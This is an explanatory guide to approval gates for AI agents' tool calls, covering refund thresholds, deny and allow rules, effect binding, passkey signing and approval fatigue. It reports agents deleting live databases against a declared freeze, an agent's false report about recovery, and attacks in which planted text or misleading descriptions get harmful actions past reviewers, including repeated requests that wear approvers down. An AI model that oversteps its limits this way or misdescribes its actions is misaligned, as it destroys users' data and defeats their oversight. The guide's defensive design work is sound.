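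AWS is stricter about small changes. Its baseline requires a reviewer even for low-risk writes, and tighter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Under that rule, Ana would have to approve every draft the assistant saved. UT Austin's scheme suits a busy clerk better, because a bad draft does almost no harm until somebody sends it.

AWS also advises against letting a language model make the final classification of a call's risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, since planted text could cause it to wrongly label a call low-risk. The classification should come from fixed rules, which can account for circumstances such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests.

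For money, the shop can estimate where to set the threshold. Let p be the chance that a call is unwanted, q the chance that Ana would stop an unwanted call, H the harm the shop couldn't undo, and c the cost of asking her. Asking is worthwhile when

pqH > c

Suppose the reviewer needs 20 seconds to check a refund and her time costs €20 an hour, so each approval request costs about 11 cents. If 1% of refunds are unwanted and she would stop half of those, asking her saves money on refunds above about €22, so €20 would be a reasonable threshold.

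The shop can only guess p at first, and planted text could make many calls unwanted at once. H should also include harm to customers, which may never appear in the shop's accounts. The formula is still useful for explaining why a prompt that people usually click through is worth so little, since the benefit is close to zero when q is.

The assistant should ask for Ana's approval immediately before the step that the shop can't undo. It can read the order, check the policy and draft the reply without asking, so that she sees the final amount and wording. If she had to approve at the start, she would decide before the assistant had read the customer's messages. UT Austin's slides describe approval just before the action as preparing an exact action and then releasing it, and contrast it with giving an agent a goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone" and letting it find the recipients as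 it goes.

A task may have several such steps. If the assistant plans to issue a refund and then email the customer about it, Ana can approve both together, but the program must not send the email if the refund fails.

### Deny, allow, ask

Huang and Zhou recommend checking rules in a fixed order. The program first refuses anything on a deny list, then runs anything on an allow list, and asks a person about everything else. A broad allow rule can't override a denial because the program checks the deny list first. A newly added tool needs approval by default until the organization classifies it.

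The shop already limits the assistant to refunds of €50. It could add these rules:

- Deny refunds above €50 and deletions of more than five customer records in one task.
- Allow reads of Ana's customers, draft replies, and refunds of up to €20 on the order in the open ticket, to a total of €100 a day.
- Ask about everything else.

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | Runs |
| Refund €12 on the order in the open ticket | Runs, if the day's total stays within €100 |
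| Refund €30 on order 4417 | Ana decides |
| Refund €80 on order 4417 | Refused |
| Delete one duplicate record | Ana decides |
| Delete 40 customer records | Refused |
| Send the reply | Ana decides |

The daily total matters because many small refunds can add up to a large loss. If the shop set no daily total and didn't limit refunds to the open ticket, planted text could trigger a €20 refund for each of Ana's 1,200 customers. That would cost €24,000, and no one would be asked to approve any of it. Huang and Zhou also warn that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and they recommend spending caps and rate limits in addition to approval.

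To apply the limit on deletions, the program has to count the rows a call would remove. It can look up the matching records, show them to Ana by name and, if she approves, delete only those records. The count should include rows in related tables too. PostgreSQL can be set to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, but it doesn't include those orders in the row count it reports.

Madden describes a simpler check in Prisma 8, a database management tool that Madden's company makes. The tool can refuse any DELETE command that has no WHERE condition. This catches a common mistake, but a command with `WHERE id > 0` would normally still delete every customer, so the shop also needs the row limit.

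### The Replit code freeze

Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's records in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr wanted a deny rule, but the freeze existed only as text given to the model, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

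SaaStr had also assumed that the preview and live versions of its application used separate databases, but they shared one. On the ninth day, after some queries returned no results, the agent ran the destructive command, which UT Austin's slides give as `npm run db:push`.

A confirmation gate might have helped, but only if Lemkin had recognised that command as dangerous. A deny rule would have suited the freeze better, because he had already decided that nothing should change.

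Replit then separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to development by default. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. The separation is the stronger fix because it protects the live records whatever the agent runs.

Newer models still sometimes exceed their instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding tasks, though still rarely. GPT-6 Astra did better, with about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

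### Why a tool's name is not enough

Madden explains that commands like `db:push` make a database match the structure described in the program's code and delete any data that no longer fits. The name doesn't suggest deletion. The command may be harmless in a test database of invented customers, but it can ruin a live one.

In July 2026, a developer lost a live database after an AI agent ran a command with an even more harmless-sounding name, `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, directly to a personal website's database, hosted by Supabase. The agent could run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

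To make this comparison, older versions of Prisma could replay all past changes in a "shadow" database. Madden explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt, because it is supposed to be disposable. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer wrote on Reddit that this happened within ten minutes of trying the agent.

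A rule that required approval for commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have missed this command. Antipov also recommends requiring approval for Prisma's migration commands, which would have paused it. The developer would then have had to notice that the address in the command belonged to the live site, and to know what Prisma does to a shadow database. A useful prompt would have shown that the command would erase 22 tables on the live site.

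About two weeks earlier, the software engineer Bruno Lemos had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to create sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests, and their cleanup step emptied the users table with TRUNCATE (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1672*, 2026). The project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database, so a rule that allowed "test" commands would not have prevented the loss. Anyone who ran those tests by hand could have lost the same data, so the agent's judgment was only part of the problem.

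GPT-5.6 caused similar trouble by deleting some users' files, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI quoted by Willison (2026). The model tried to point the setting for the user's home directory to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off its other protections.

The approval gate should classify a call by its effect at its destination. The most reliable way to separate test from production is to give test tools a credential that the live database rejects. Prisma 8, which no longer uses a shadow database, instead labels each planned change as destructive or not and stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure. Prisma will not run a change planned for one version on a database with another.

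This refusal, which Madden presents as protection against a wrong address, works only if the versions differ. A test copy may have exactly the same structure as the live database, in which case the marker doesn't distinguish them. The shop could add a label to the live database and have its test programs stop when they find it.

A general SQL tool is harder still to classify, because the same `run_sql` function can count Ana's orders or delete all her customers. The first word of the query isn't a reliable guide, since a PostgreSQL query that begins with SELECT can call a function that deletes rows. The shop could run queries the model writes through an account without permission to change data, and allow changes only through narrow functions such as `delete_customer`. The gate can then check a customer number instead of interpreting SQL.

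### The Model Context Protocol's hints

The shop knows its own tools, but many agents also use tools written by others. Servers that follow the Model Context Protocol can describe each tool with four optional hints. If a server leaves one out, the default is the more cautious answer:

| Hint | What it describes | Default | Value for the shop's refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | False |
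| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something | True | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | False | True, if each reference number is paid only once |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties | True | True |

An agent's software can use the hints to run a read-only tool without approval and ask a person before running a destructive one. According to the protocol's blog, many servers omit the hints, and agent software varies in how strictly it applies the cautious defaults.

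The hints aren't enforced, so a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The answer depends partly on the label. If a client believes an unknown server's claim that a tool is destructive, the worst result is an unnecessary question to the user, but believing that the tool is read-only could lead to the loss of the user's files.

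Even an honest hint describes a tool rather than a particular call. `run_sql` has one setting for both counting and deleting.

The danger also depends on what else the agent can do. The blog cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Ana's assistant has all three when it can read customer records, read incoming messages and send replies. A read-only hint on the address lookup tool would be accurate, but the lookup could still supply the data for a leak. Ana therefore has good reason to require her approval even for a reply to the customer who wrote in, who may have planted instructions in the message.

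### Making mistakes reversible

If the shop can make an action easy to undo, it may not need Ana's approval, because a mistake would do less harm even if nobody was paying attention.

The assistant could delete a customer's record by marking it as deleted and hiding it, while a separate program erases it 30 days later. The assistant's database account should not have permission to erase records, or the assistant could skip the delay. The shop could then let the assistant remove duplicates without approval. Somebody still has to notice a mistake within the 30 days. An empty customer table is obvious, but one missing record may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

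Backups can cover larger losses if the agent can't reach them. At PocketOS the agent could reach the backups, which a separate credential would prevent. Restoring a backup can still lose recent changes. If the shop makes a backup at 2 a.m. and loses its data at 4 p.m., it loses 14 hours of orders unless it has also kept a log of later changes.

People also have to know that a backup exists. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent's false report about recovery, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr recovered its data. Antipov says the developer whose 22 tables disappeared recovered most of the content but had to rebuild part of the site.

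The shop can also test a change on a copy of the database before changing the original. Madden describes a planned service that would duplicate a live database, apply the change to the duplicate and report the result. The report would make an approval step more useful, because a developer who can't interpret a migration command can understand that 22 tables would be empty. The service could also back up the original immediately before changing it. Because the service would run the change itself, the agent would need neither the live database's password nor access to the copy, which contains the same private data.

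Some actions can't really be undone. Once a stranger has read a customer's address, nobody can make it secret again. The shop can apologise for an email but can't make the recipient forget it, and a customer who received a refund by mistake may refuse to return it.

A delay can keep even these actions reversible for a while. The shop could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and refunds until the evening, so that Ana can cancel them. This works well for mistakes she is likely to notice herself, such as a refund on the wrong order when the customer calls back. It adds little protection against planted text that also makes the assistant's answer look normal, because she would have no reason to check the held actions.

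## What an approval must be tied to

Suppose the assistant tells Ana it has found a duplicate customer record and asks whether to delete it, without giving a customer number. She answers yes. If the assistant then deletes the wrong record, by mistake or because of planted text, the shop's log will still show that she agreed.

A confirmation gate works only if Ana sees what will run and her refusal stops it. Effect binding helps with both by tying each approval to the exact action and arguments that will run. The approval is then valid for nothing else, and an action without a matching approval doesn't run.

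In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill propose that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and only if it covers exactly the action that runs. They compare this to logging in with a password and a code from a phone. The code helps because a thief with the password still needs the phone, but it adds no protection if the user types both into the same fake website. A "yes" in the agent's own chat window has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the agent can write the question and may be able to supply the answer.

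They break the test down into seven properties:

| Property | Requirement | What could happen to Ana without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing the agent controls can produce or answer the approval | The assistant approves its own deletion |
| Effect binding | Only the approved action can run | She approves one deletion and a different record disappears |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | Monday's approval deletes something on Friday |
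| Trusted display | Trusted code builds the prompt from the call itself | She reads the assistant's description, which leaves something out |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check who approved what | The shop can't prove that she approved the deletion |
| Limited standing permissions | A rule that approves similar actions stays within the limits she set | Permission to delete one record spreads to others |
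| Flood resistance | An agent can't win approval by asking many times | She approves the twentieth request to make it stop |

### A gate for one deletion

Customer records 20118 and 20931 both belong to someone called Jonas Weber, and the assistant wants to delete 20931. A sound gate would handle the call like this:

1. **Intercept.** A program outside the model receives the call. It runs where the assistant can't alter it and holds the only credential that can delete customers.
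2. **Standardise.** The program rewrites the call in a fixed format.
3. **Compute a digest.** It turns the standard text into a short fingerprint.
4. **Display.** It shows Ana a card that it has built from the call and the database.
5. **Record.** It stores her decision with the digest.
6. **Check.** Just before the deletion, it confirms that nothing she relied on has changed.
7. **Run once.** It marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored.
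8. **Keep a receipt.** It saves the call, the decision and the result.

The fixed format is necessary because a program can write the same call in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order. After the second step, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "delete_customer",
  "agent": "support-assistant",
  "customer": 20931,
  "database": "live",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T12:10:00Z",
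  "request": 881,
  "state": "fingerprint of the facts on the card",
  "user": "ana"
}
```

Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard, RFC 8785, to fix the order and spacing. Their gate, called ASU, also standardises values, for instance by putting email addresses in lower case and writing out file paths in full. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, so an agent can't add a field that the gate can't interpret.

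The digest comes from SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into 64 characters. If one digit of the customer number changes, the digest changes too, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same digest. The program can therefore compare two calls by comparing their digests.

### The card Ana reads

The card for this deletion could contain:

| Delete 1 customer record? | |
|---|---|
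| Record to delete | Customer 20931, Jonas Weber, jonas.weber@example.com, no orders |
| Record that stays | Customer 20118, Jonas Weber, weber.family@example.com, 3 orders |
| Deleted with it | 1 saved delivery address |
| Where | Live customer database |
| Can the shop undo it? | Only from a backup |
| Answer by | 12:10, or the request lapses |
| Assistant's note (not checked) | These records belong to the same person. |

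Only the note comes from the model. The program takes the customer number from the stored call and looks up everything else itself. The two email addresses give Ana a reason to wonder whether these are a father and son, which the note would not have done.

The design by Kodathala and colleagues also requires the card to list every recipient or account in its title, make invisible characters visible, and warn the reader when it has shortened a long value. The card must keep names that the agent may have chosen separate from its own labels. Two different calls must never produce the same card, so Ana's card needs customer numbers as well as names.

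### If the record changes while she decides

Ana opens the card at 12:02. At 12:04, the customer logs in to account 20931 and places an order. Ana approves the deletion at 12:05. The call is still "delete customer 20931", so a digest of the call alone would match. But if the database deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, the new order will disappear, although the record Ana reviewed had no orders.

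The `state` field prevents this. It holds a fingerprint of the facts on the card, such as both customers' details and their order counts. After Ana approves, the program does the following:

1. It begins a database transaction and locks both customers' rows.
2. It reads the facts again and recomputes the digest.
3. If the digest matches, it deletes the record. Otherwise it cancels the transaction and shows Ana a new card.

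Without the lock, an order could arrive between the check and the deletion. If the database requires every order to belong to an existing customer, PostgreSQL makes a new order for a locked customer wait. After the deletion, that order fails with an error instead of disappearing without one.

The fingerprint should cover the facts on the card and little else. If it included the time of the customer's last visit, every new visit would needlessly cancel the approval.

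The digest in Kodathala and colleagues' design covers the call's arguments but not the current contents of the record, so it would not detect the new order by itself. They mention another design, AID-Guard, which rechecks the outside service's state just before a change becomes final. This check is harder when another company runs the service, because Ana's shop can't lock a record at its payment company.

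An approval also doesn't replace the permission checks. If a supervisor moves Jonas Weber to another clerk at 12:04, the row policy should still block the deletion, even though Ana has approved it.

### Running it once

The program has to use up the approval before it acts on it. In SQL, it could do so with one command:

```sql
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = 881 AND status = 'approved'
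  AND expires_at > now();
```

If two copies of the request arrive at the same moment, PostgreSQL changes a row for only one of them, and only that copy may continue. If the approvals are in the same database as the customers, the program can put this command and the deletion in one transaction, so either both take effect or neither does.

That isn't possible for a refund through a payment company. If the program crashes after using up the approval, it may have no record of whether the refund was paid. It can safely retry with the same reference number if the payment company pays only once for each number.

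The program runs the stored call instead of having the assistant resend it. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the assistant gets only a request number while it waits. If it resubmits the call with different arguments, the gate returns an error and runs nothing.

The receipt must contain enough to settle a dispute. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its hosting platform, includes a sample table for recording approvals. The table stores the task's number, the decision, the person, the time and an optional reason, but neither the arguments nor a digest. With that table alone, Ana's shop could show that she approved something at 12:05, but not what she approved. Cloudflare calls the log immutable, but the sample creates an ordinary table that other code could edit. Kodathala and colleagues instead link each log entry to the previous one with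 a keyed digest, so nobody without the key can rewrite an entry unnoticed.

### Expiry, silence and refusal

Ana might go to lunch without answering. The longer the request waits, the more likely it is that the facts on the card are out of date. Suppose customer records change at random, once every ten days on average. The chance that a record changes during a wait of t days is then

1 − e^(−t/10)

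That is about 0.07% for a ten-minute wait and 50% for a seven-day wait. An organization that allows long waits therefore has a much greater need for the check before running than one that asks for an answer within ten minutes.

In Cloudflare's example, an agent waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours.

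The gate should treat a request that expires unanswered as refused, but a developer can easily get this wrong. The first example on Cloudflare's page waits for approval and then processes the expense without checking whether an approval came back. A later example does check, and stops the task if none did. If an expired wait returns nothing, as the later example assumes, a developer who copied the first could let an expense through without approval.

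If the assistant gets a five-minute token before asking Ana, the token may expire before she answers. It is better for the gate to get the token after she approves. This also means no token for the deletion exists while she is deciding.

A refusal should cover more requests than an approval does. If a refusal applied only to one digest, the assistant could change a minor detail and ask again. After Ana refuses a request to delete customer 20931, the gate should refuse every other request to delete that customer for the rest of the task.

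### Saving a paused task

A task may wait hours for Ana's answer, and the program may stop running in that time. The shop therefore has to save the pending call, the calls that have already run and their results, then continue from there after she answers.

Cloudflare offers a way to tie an approval to a specific action for agents whose model writes a short program instead of making single tool calls. When the program reaches an action that needs approval, Cloudflare's software stores the function and its arguments and stops the program. After a person approves, the software reruns the program from the beginning. It returns the saved results of calls that had already finished instead of making them again, and then runs the approved call.

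In Ana's case, the program might read order 4417, refund €30 and then try to delete the duplicate. On the second run, it gets the saved results for the order and the refund, so the customer doesn't receive €30 twice. Those results may be hours old, so the program should look up the order's delivery status again before writing to the customer about it. Because a program that uses the current time or a random number might produce different arguments on the second run, the gate should compare the digest again before it runs the call.

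### The precedent in payment rules

Banks faced a similar problem with online payments. A customer who enters a code from her phone proves that she is there, but an ordinary code contains nothing about the payment, so a thief who gets hold of the code could use it to approve a different payment.

The European Union addressed this in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which covers strong customer authentication, the requirement to confirm a payer's identity in at least two independent ways. Because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the regulation requires "dynamic linking" of the authentication to the payment. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets out four requirements:

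- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to both.
- The payment provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee.
- Any change to either must make the code invalid.

Providers must also protect the information that the payer sees from tampering throughout the process, which corresponds to a trusted display.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. A code tied only to these would still be valid if two refunds of €30 and €10 swapped recipients. So if Ana approves 40 refunds for the assistant to issue overnight, her approval should include the amount for each customer.

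The amount and payee describe a payment well, but other actions have more details that matter, such as the text of an email or a second recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only the payee and amount, using a simulated approver that overlooked some differences. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% when the card showed everything.

A new Payment Services Regulation will eventually govern strong customer authentication directly in every EU member state, according to PwC Legal. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, but that Parliament had yet to vote. The regulation's measures would start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Radiocor.

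The Council's text affects agents that shop for people. Payments that a merchant starts, such as a monthly subscription charge, can skip strong authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, explains that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request would not qualify for this exemption. A customer could still give the merchant itself a standing mandate.

### Signing an action with a passkey

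A passkey can link an approval to any kind of action. It is a login credential that, like DPoP, uses a pair of keys. The user keeps the private key, and the website stores the public key. To log Ana in, the website sends an unpredictable value called a challenge. Her phone prompts her to unlock it, then signs the challenge and the website's address.

Kodathala and colleagues compute the challenge from the action's digest, the request number and a value that is never reused, so the phone's signature is valid only for this request to delete customer 20931. An auditor can check the signature with Ana's public key, and the shop couldn't have forged it because it has never had her private key. A six-digit code from an app isn't tied to an action, and if the shop has the secret that generates the codes, it could have produced the code itself.

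The phone signs the challenge but doesn't display it. Ana sees only what the approval page shows, so a malicious page could show her one deletion and have her sign another. The page must therefore come from the gate, not the assistant. The shop must also make sure that Ana herself registers her passkey. Kodathala and colleagues do this with a one-time link that the agent never receives.

### Approval on a separate device

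CIBA, which stands for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, is a login standard that lets one device start a request and another approve it. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the example of a customer who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's till. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA)*, a vendor's guide, recommends it as a way to meet the European payment rules. For Ana, it would work like this:

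1. The assistant's software tells the login service that it needs her approval.
2. The login service immediately returns a request identifier with an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example.
3. The service contacts Ana's phone, where she confirms who she is and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the software trades the identifier for an access token. The identifier then stops working.

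The request can include a short "binding message" that appears on both devices, so the user can tell that both belong to the same transaction. A code like `W4SCT`, the standard's example, would help Ana match her phone to her computer screen, but it would not help her judge the deletion. The message is optional in the standard, but ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires it in its own version and uses it for a readable statement of purpose.

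The program that intercepts the call should write the approval message, or send the details in structured form as a rich authorization request. A message written by the agent isn't a trusted display, even if it is readable.

CIBA also produces a token rather than a signature over the action. Although the identifier works only once, the token may work many times, and the login service may issue a refresh token with it. If the shop uses CIBA for single approvals, it should turn off refresh tokens and have the receiving service accept each access token only once.

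A login service can stop strangers from sending requests to someone's phone by requiring a secret "user code" at the start. This doesn't suit an agent well, because a code that Ana types into the assistant's chat is exposed to the model. Fernandez and colleagues say that software that already has a secure session with the user typically doesn't need the code.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers who want a confirmation gate often use the one in an existing runtime, the software that runs an agent's steps. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google ADK. They tested nine by running them and assessed OpenClaw by reading its code. One of the ten has no approval feature, and two have a second type of approval that they assessed separately.

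| Property | Approval features measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect binding | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Single use | 7 | 2 passed, 5 passed in part |
| Flood resistance within one run | 7 | All failed |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK and one of AutoGen's two approval features passed the test for effect binding. In the four that failed, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. Other researchers have found the same problem in released products. In five of the runtimes, a model could flood the person with 20 pending requests in a single turn.

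The researchers judged some properties by reading code instead of running tests. They found no runtime that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. They didn't measure independence either, because an approval function that runs in the same process as the agent fails that requirement by definition.

These results cover each runtime's standard feature, and they show that a developer can't assume a function called "approve" provides effect binding. Some products built on these runtimes may still be safe, because a careful developer can add a trusted display or store approvals elsewhere.

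Binding already works in some other designs. In the researchers' tests, an approval design from Microsoft blocked attempts to change an action after approval, and Google's protocol for agent payments rejected every attack on binding. Weaknesses in what the user is shown are more common. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server ask the user a question through a form, and the Python kit passes on the server's wording unchanged. The protocol directs sensitive requests to a separate web page instead.

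### What the proof covers

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to analyse ASU. In their model, the attacker controls the agent completely, choosing every call and every word of explanation. Tamarin proved that, under three assumptions, an action runs only if the person approved that action beforehand. It also proved that each approval permits at most one execution, without needing any of the assumptions:

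| Assumption | What Tamarin found without it |
|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent describes a small payment to a friend, and the person approves a large one to an attacker |
| Only the real user can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own and approves its own calls |
| The approval page shows the action that the phone will sign | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another |

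Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and every result matched what the researchers expected. This is strong evidence that the design is sound, but the proof covers a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of code that implement it, and the model leaves out expiry times.

If the agent misleads a person with a false description, the person's signature is still valid for the action that runs. Ana's signature would prove that her phone was used to approve the deletion of customer 20931, but not that she understood what she was approving.

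### How much the trusted card helps

No people took part in the experiments. Simulated approvers or language models made every decision, so the results measure what an approver could notice on different cards, but not what Ana would notice.

One experiment replayed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action, and a simulated approver compared the card it saw with the task. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the gate's rules allowed without approval. The simulated approver never overlooked a difference, so these results are a best case.

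A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it could see one. For this approver, the trusted card made no difference when it included the explanation, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%, which is a good reason for Ana's shop to hide the assistant's note or leave it off the card.

The researchers then had 15 language models from nine companies act as automated reviewers, which approve or block tool calls in place of a person. Each model saw the user's original request and judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the outsider. When the trusted card listed both recipients, all 15 refused.

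| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models together | 30% | 98% |
| Attacks refused, weakest to strongest model | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless actions refused | 0% | 16% |

Models that refused almost nothing when shown the description refused nearly every attack when shown the card, which suggests they had lacked information rather than judgment. In one case, an attack and a harmless action had identical descriptions, so no reviewer who saw only the descriptions could have told them apart.

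The 16% refusal rate for harmless actions is less worrying than it looks. The researchers had used dummy text such as `<report placeholder>` in place of real messages, and models that saw it on the card objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. They gave this reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The dummy text doesn't explain the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss. But there were only 34 test cases, all written by the researchers, so neither rate reliably predicts how the models would do in a real shop.

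### A second device and repeated requests

A separate phone added no measurable protection. The full design gave the same results as a trusted card on the agent's own machine, with no phone or signature, in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three comparisons differed because only the full design let users approve similar actions in advance.

This was partly built into the experiment, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the machine's display. A phone matters more when a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop and could interfere with what appears on the screen. Ana's assistant runs on the shop's server, and she can approve its requests in her own browser on a page from the gate. For her, the main benefit of a phone with a passkey would be a signature that the shop can show to someone else.

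The design remained weak against repeated requests. Without request limits, an agent that kept asking always eventually got a harmful action past the simulated approver. The researchers then allowed one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals, but it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If an approver overlooks one harmful request in five, and the gate locks the agent out after three refusals, the chance that a harmful request gets through before the lockout is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A lockout after the first refusal would reduce this to 20%, but Ana couldn't correct even one mistake without stopping the assistant for the rest of the session.

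## Whether people notice a dangerous request

Effect binding ensures that the program deletes only the customer record shown on Ana's card. It doesn't ensure that she reads the card or, if she does, that she suspects there are a father and son. The tests of the trusted card involved no people, so evidence about what someone in her position would notice has to come from other studies.

### Approval fatigue

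Approval fatigue means paying less attention to approval requests after answering many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stop looking closely after clicking "approve" many times. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core weakness of asking people to approve each action.

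People were overlooking permission requests before AI agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A 2012 study of Android phones found that few users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app listed at installation. Research from 2010 found that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if they looked like familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, a 2013 field study of browser warnings found that some designs worked much better than others.

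An agent's requests are harder to judge than a phone app's. Phone apps request access to familiar things, such as contacts or the camera, while a coding agent may request permission to run a command that it has just written and that nobody has seen before.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

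Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated reviewer. Its published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone.

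Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers refused so few dangerous commands overall, because they approved about five in six even near the start of a session.

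The testers were probably less careful than a developer who could lose months of work by approving the deletion of a database, because they could reasonably assume that a machine set up for a study held nothing valuable. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Ana would catch a bad deletion in her own shop. The fall during a session is better evidence about people in general, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning and the end.

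Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it made the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for several plans.

Even so, the shop's approval threshold depends heavily on Ana's attention. By the earlier estimate, asking her is worthwhile for refunds above about €22 if she stops half of the unwanted ones. If she stopped only 13.6%, the threshold would rise to about €82, and at 5% to about €222. The assistant can't refund more than €50, so at either of these lower rates, asking her would cost more than it saved.

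### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but the rate can't establish that by itself, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Careful person | Inattentive person |
|---|---|---|
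| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different method, whereas she has little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

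A rising approval rate is hard to interpret too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

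Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code over time because they learned that it was good, ran out of time, or fell into a habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, partly because comments on specific lines fell by 22% as reviewers gained experience, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could mean that the reviewers had a growing backlog.

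The shop can learn more from how long Ana spends on each request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies two warning signs: review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or it doesn't rise when the actions become more complex. If Ana takes four seconds to approve deleting one record and four seconds to approve deleting five, she probably isn't comparing names and addresses.

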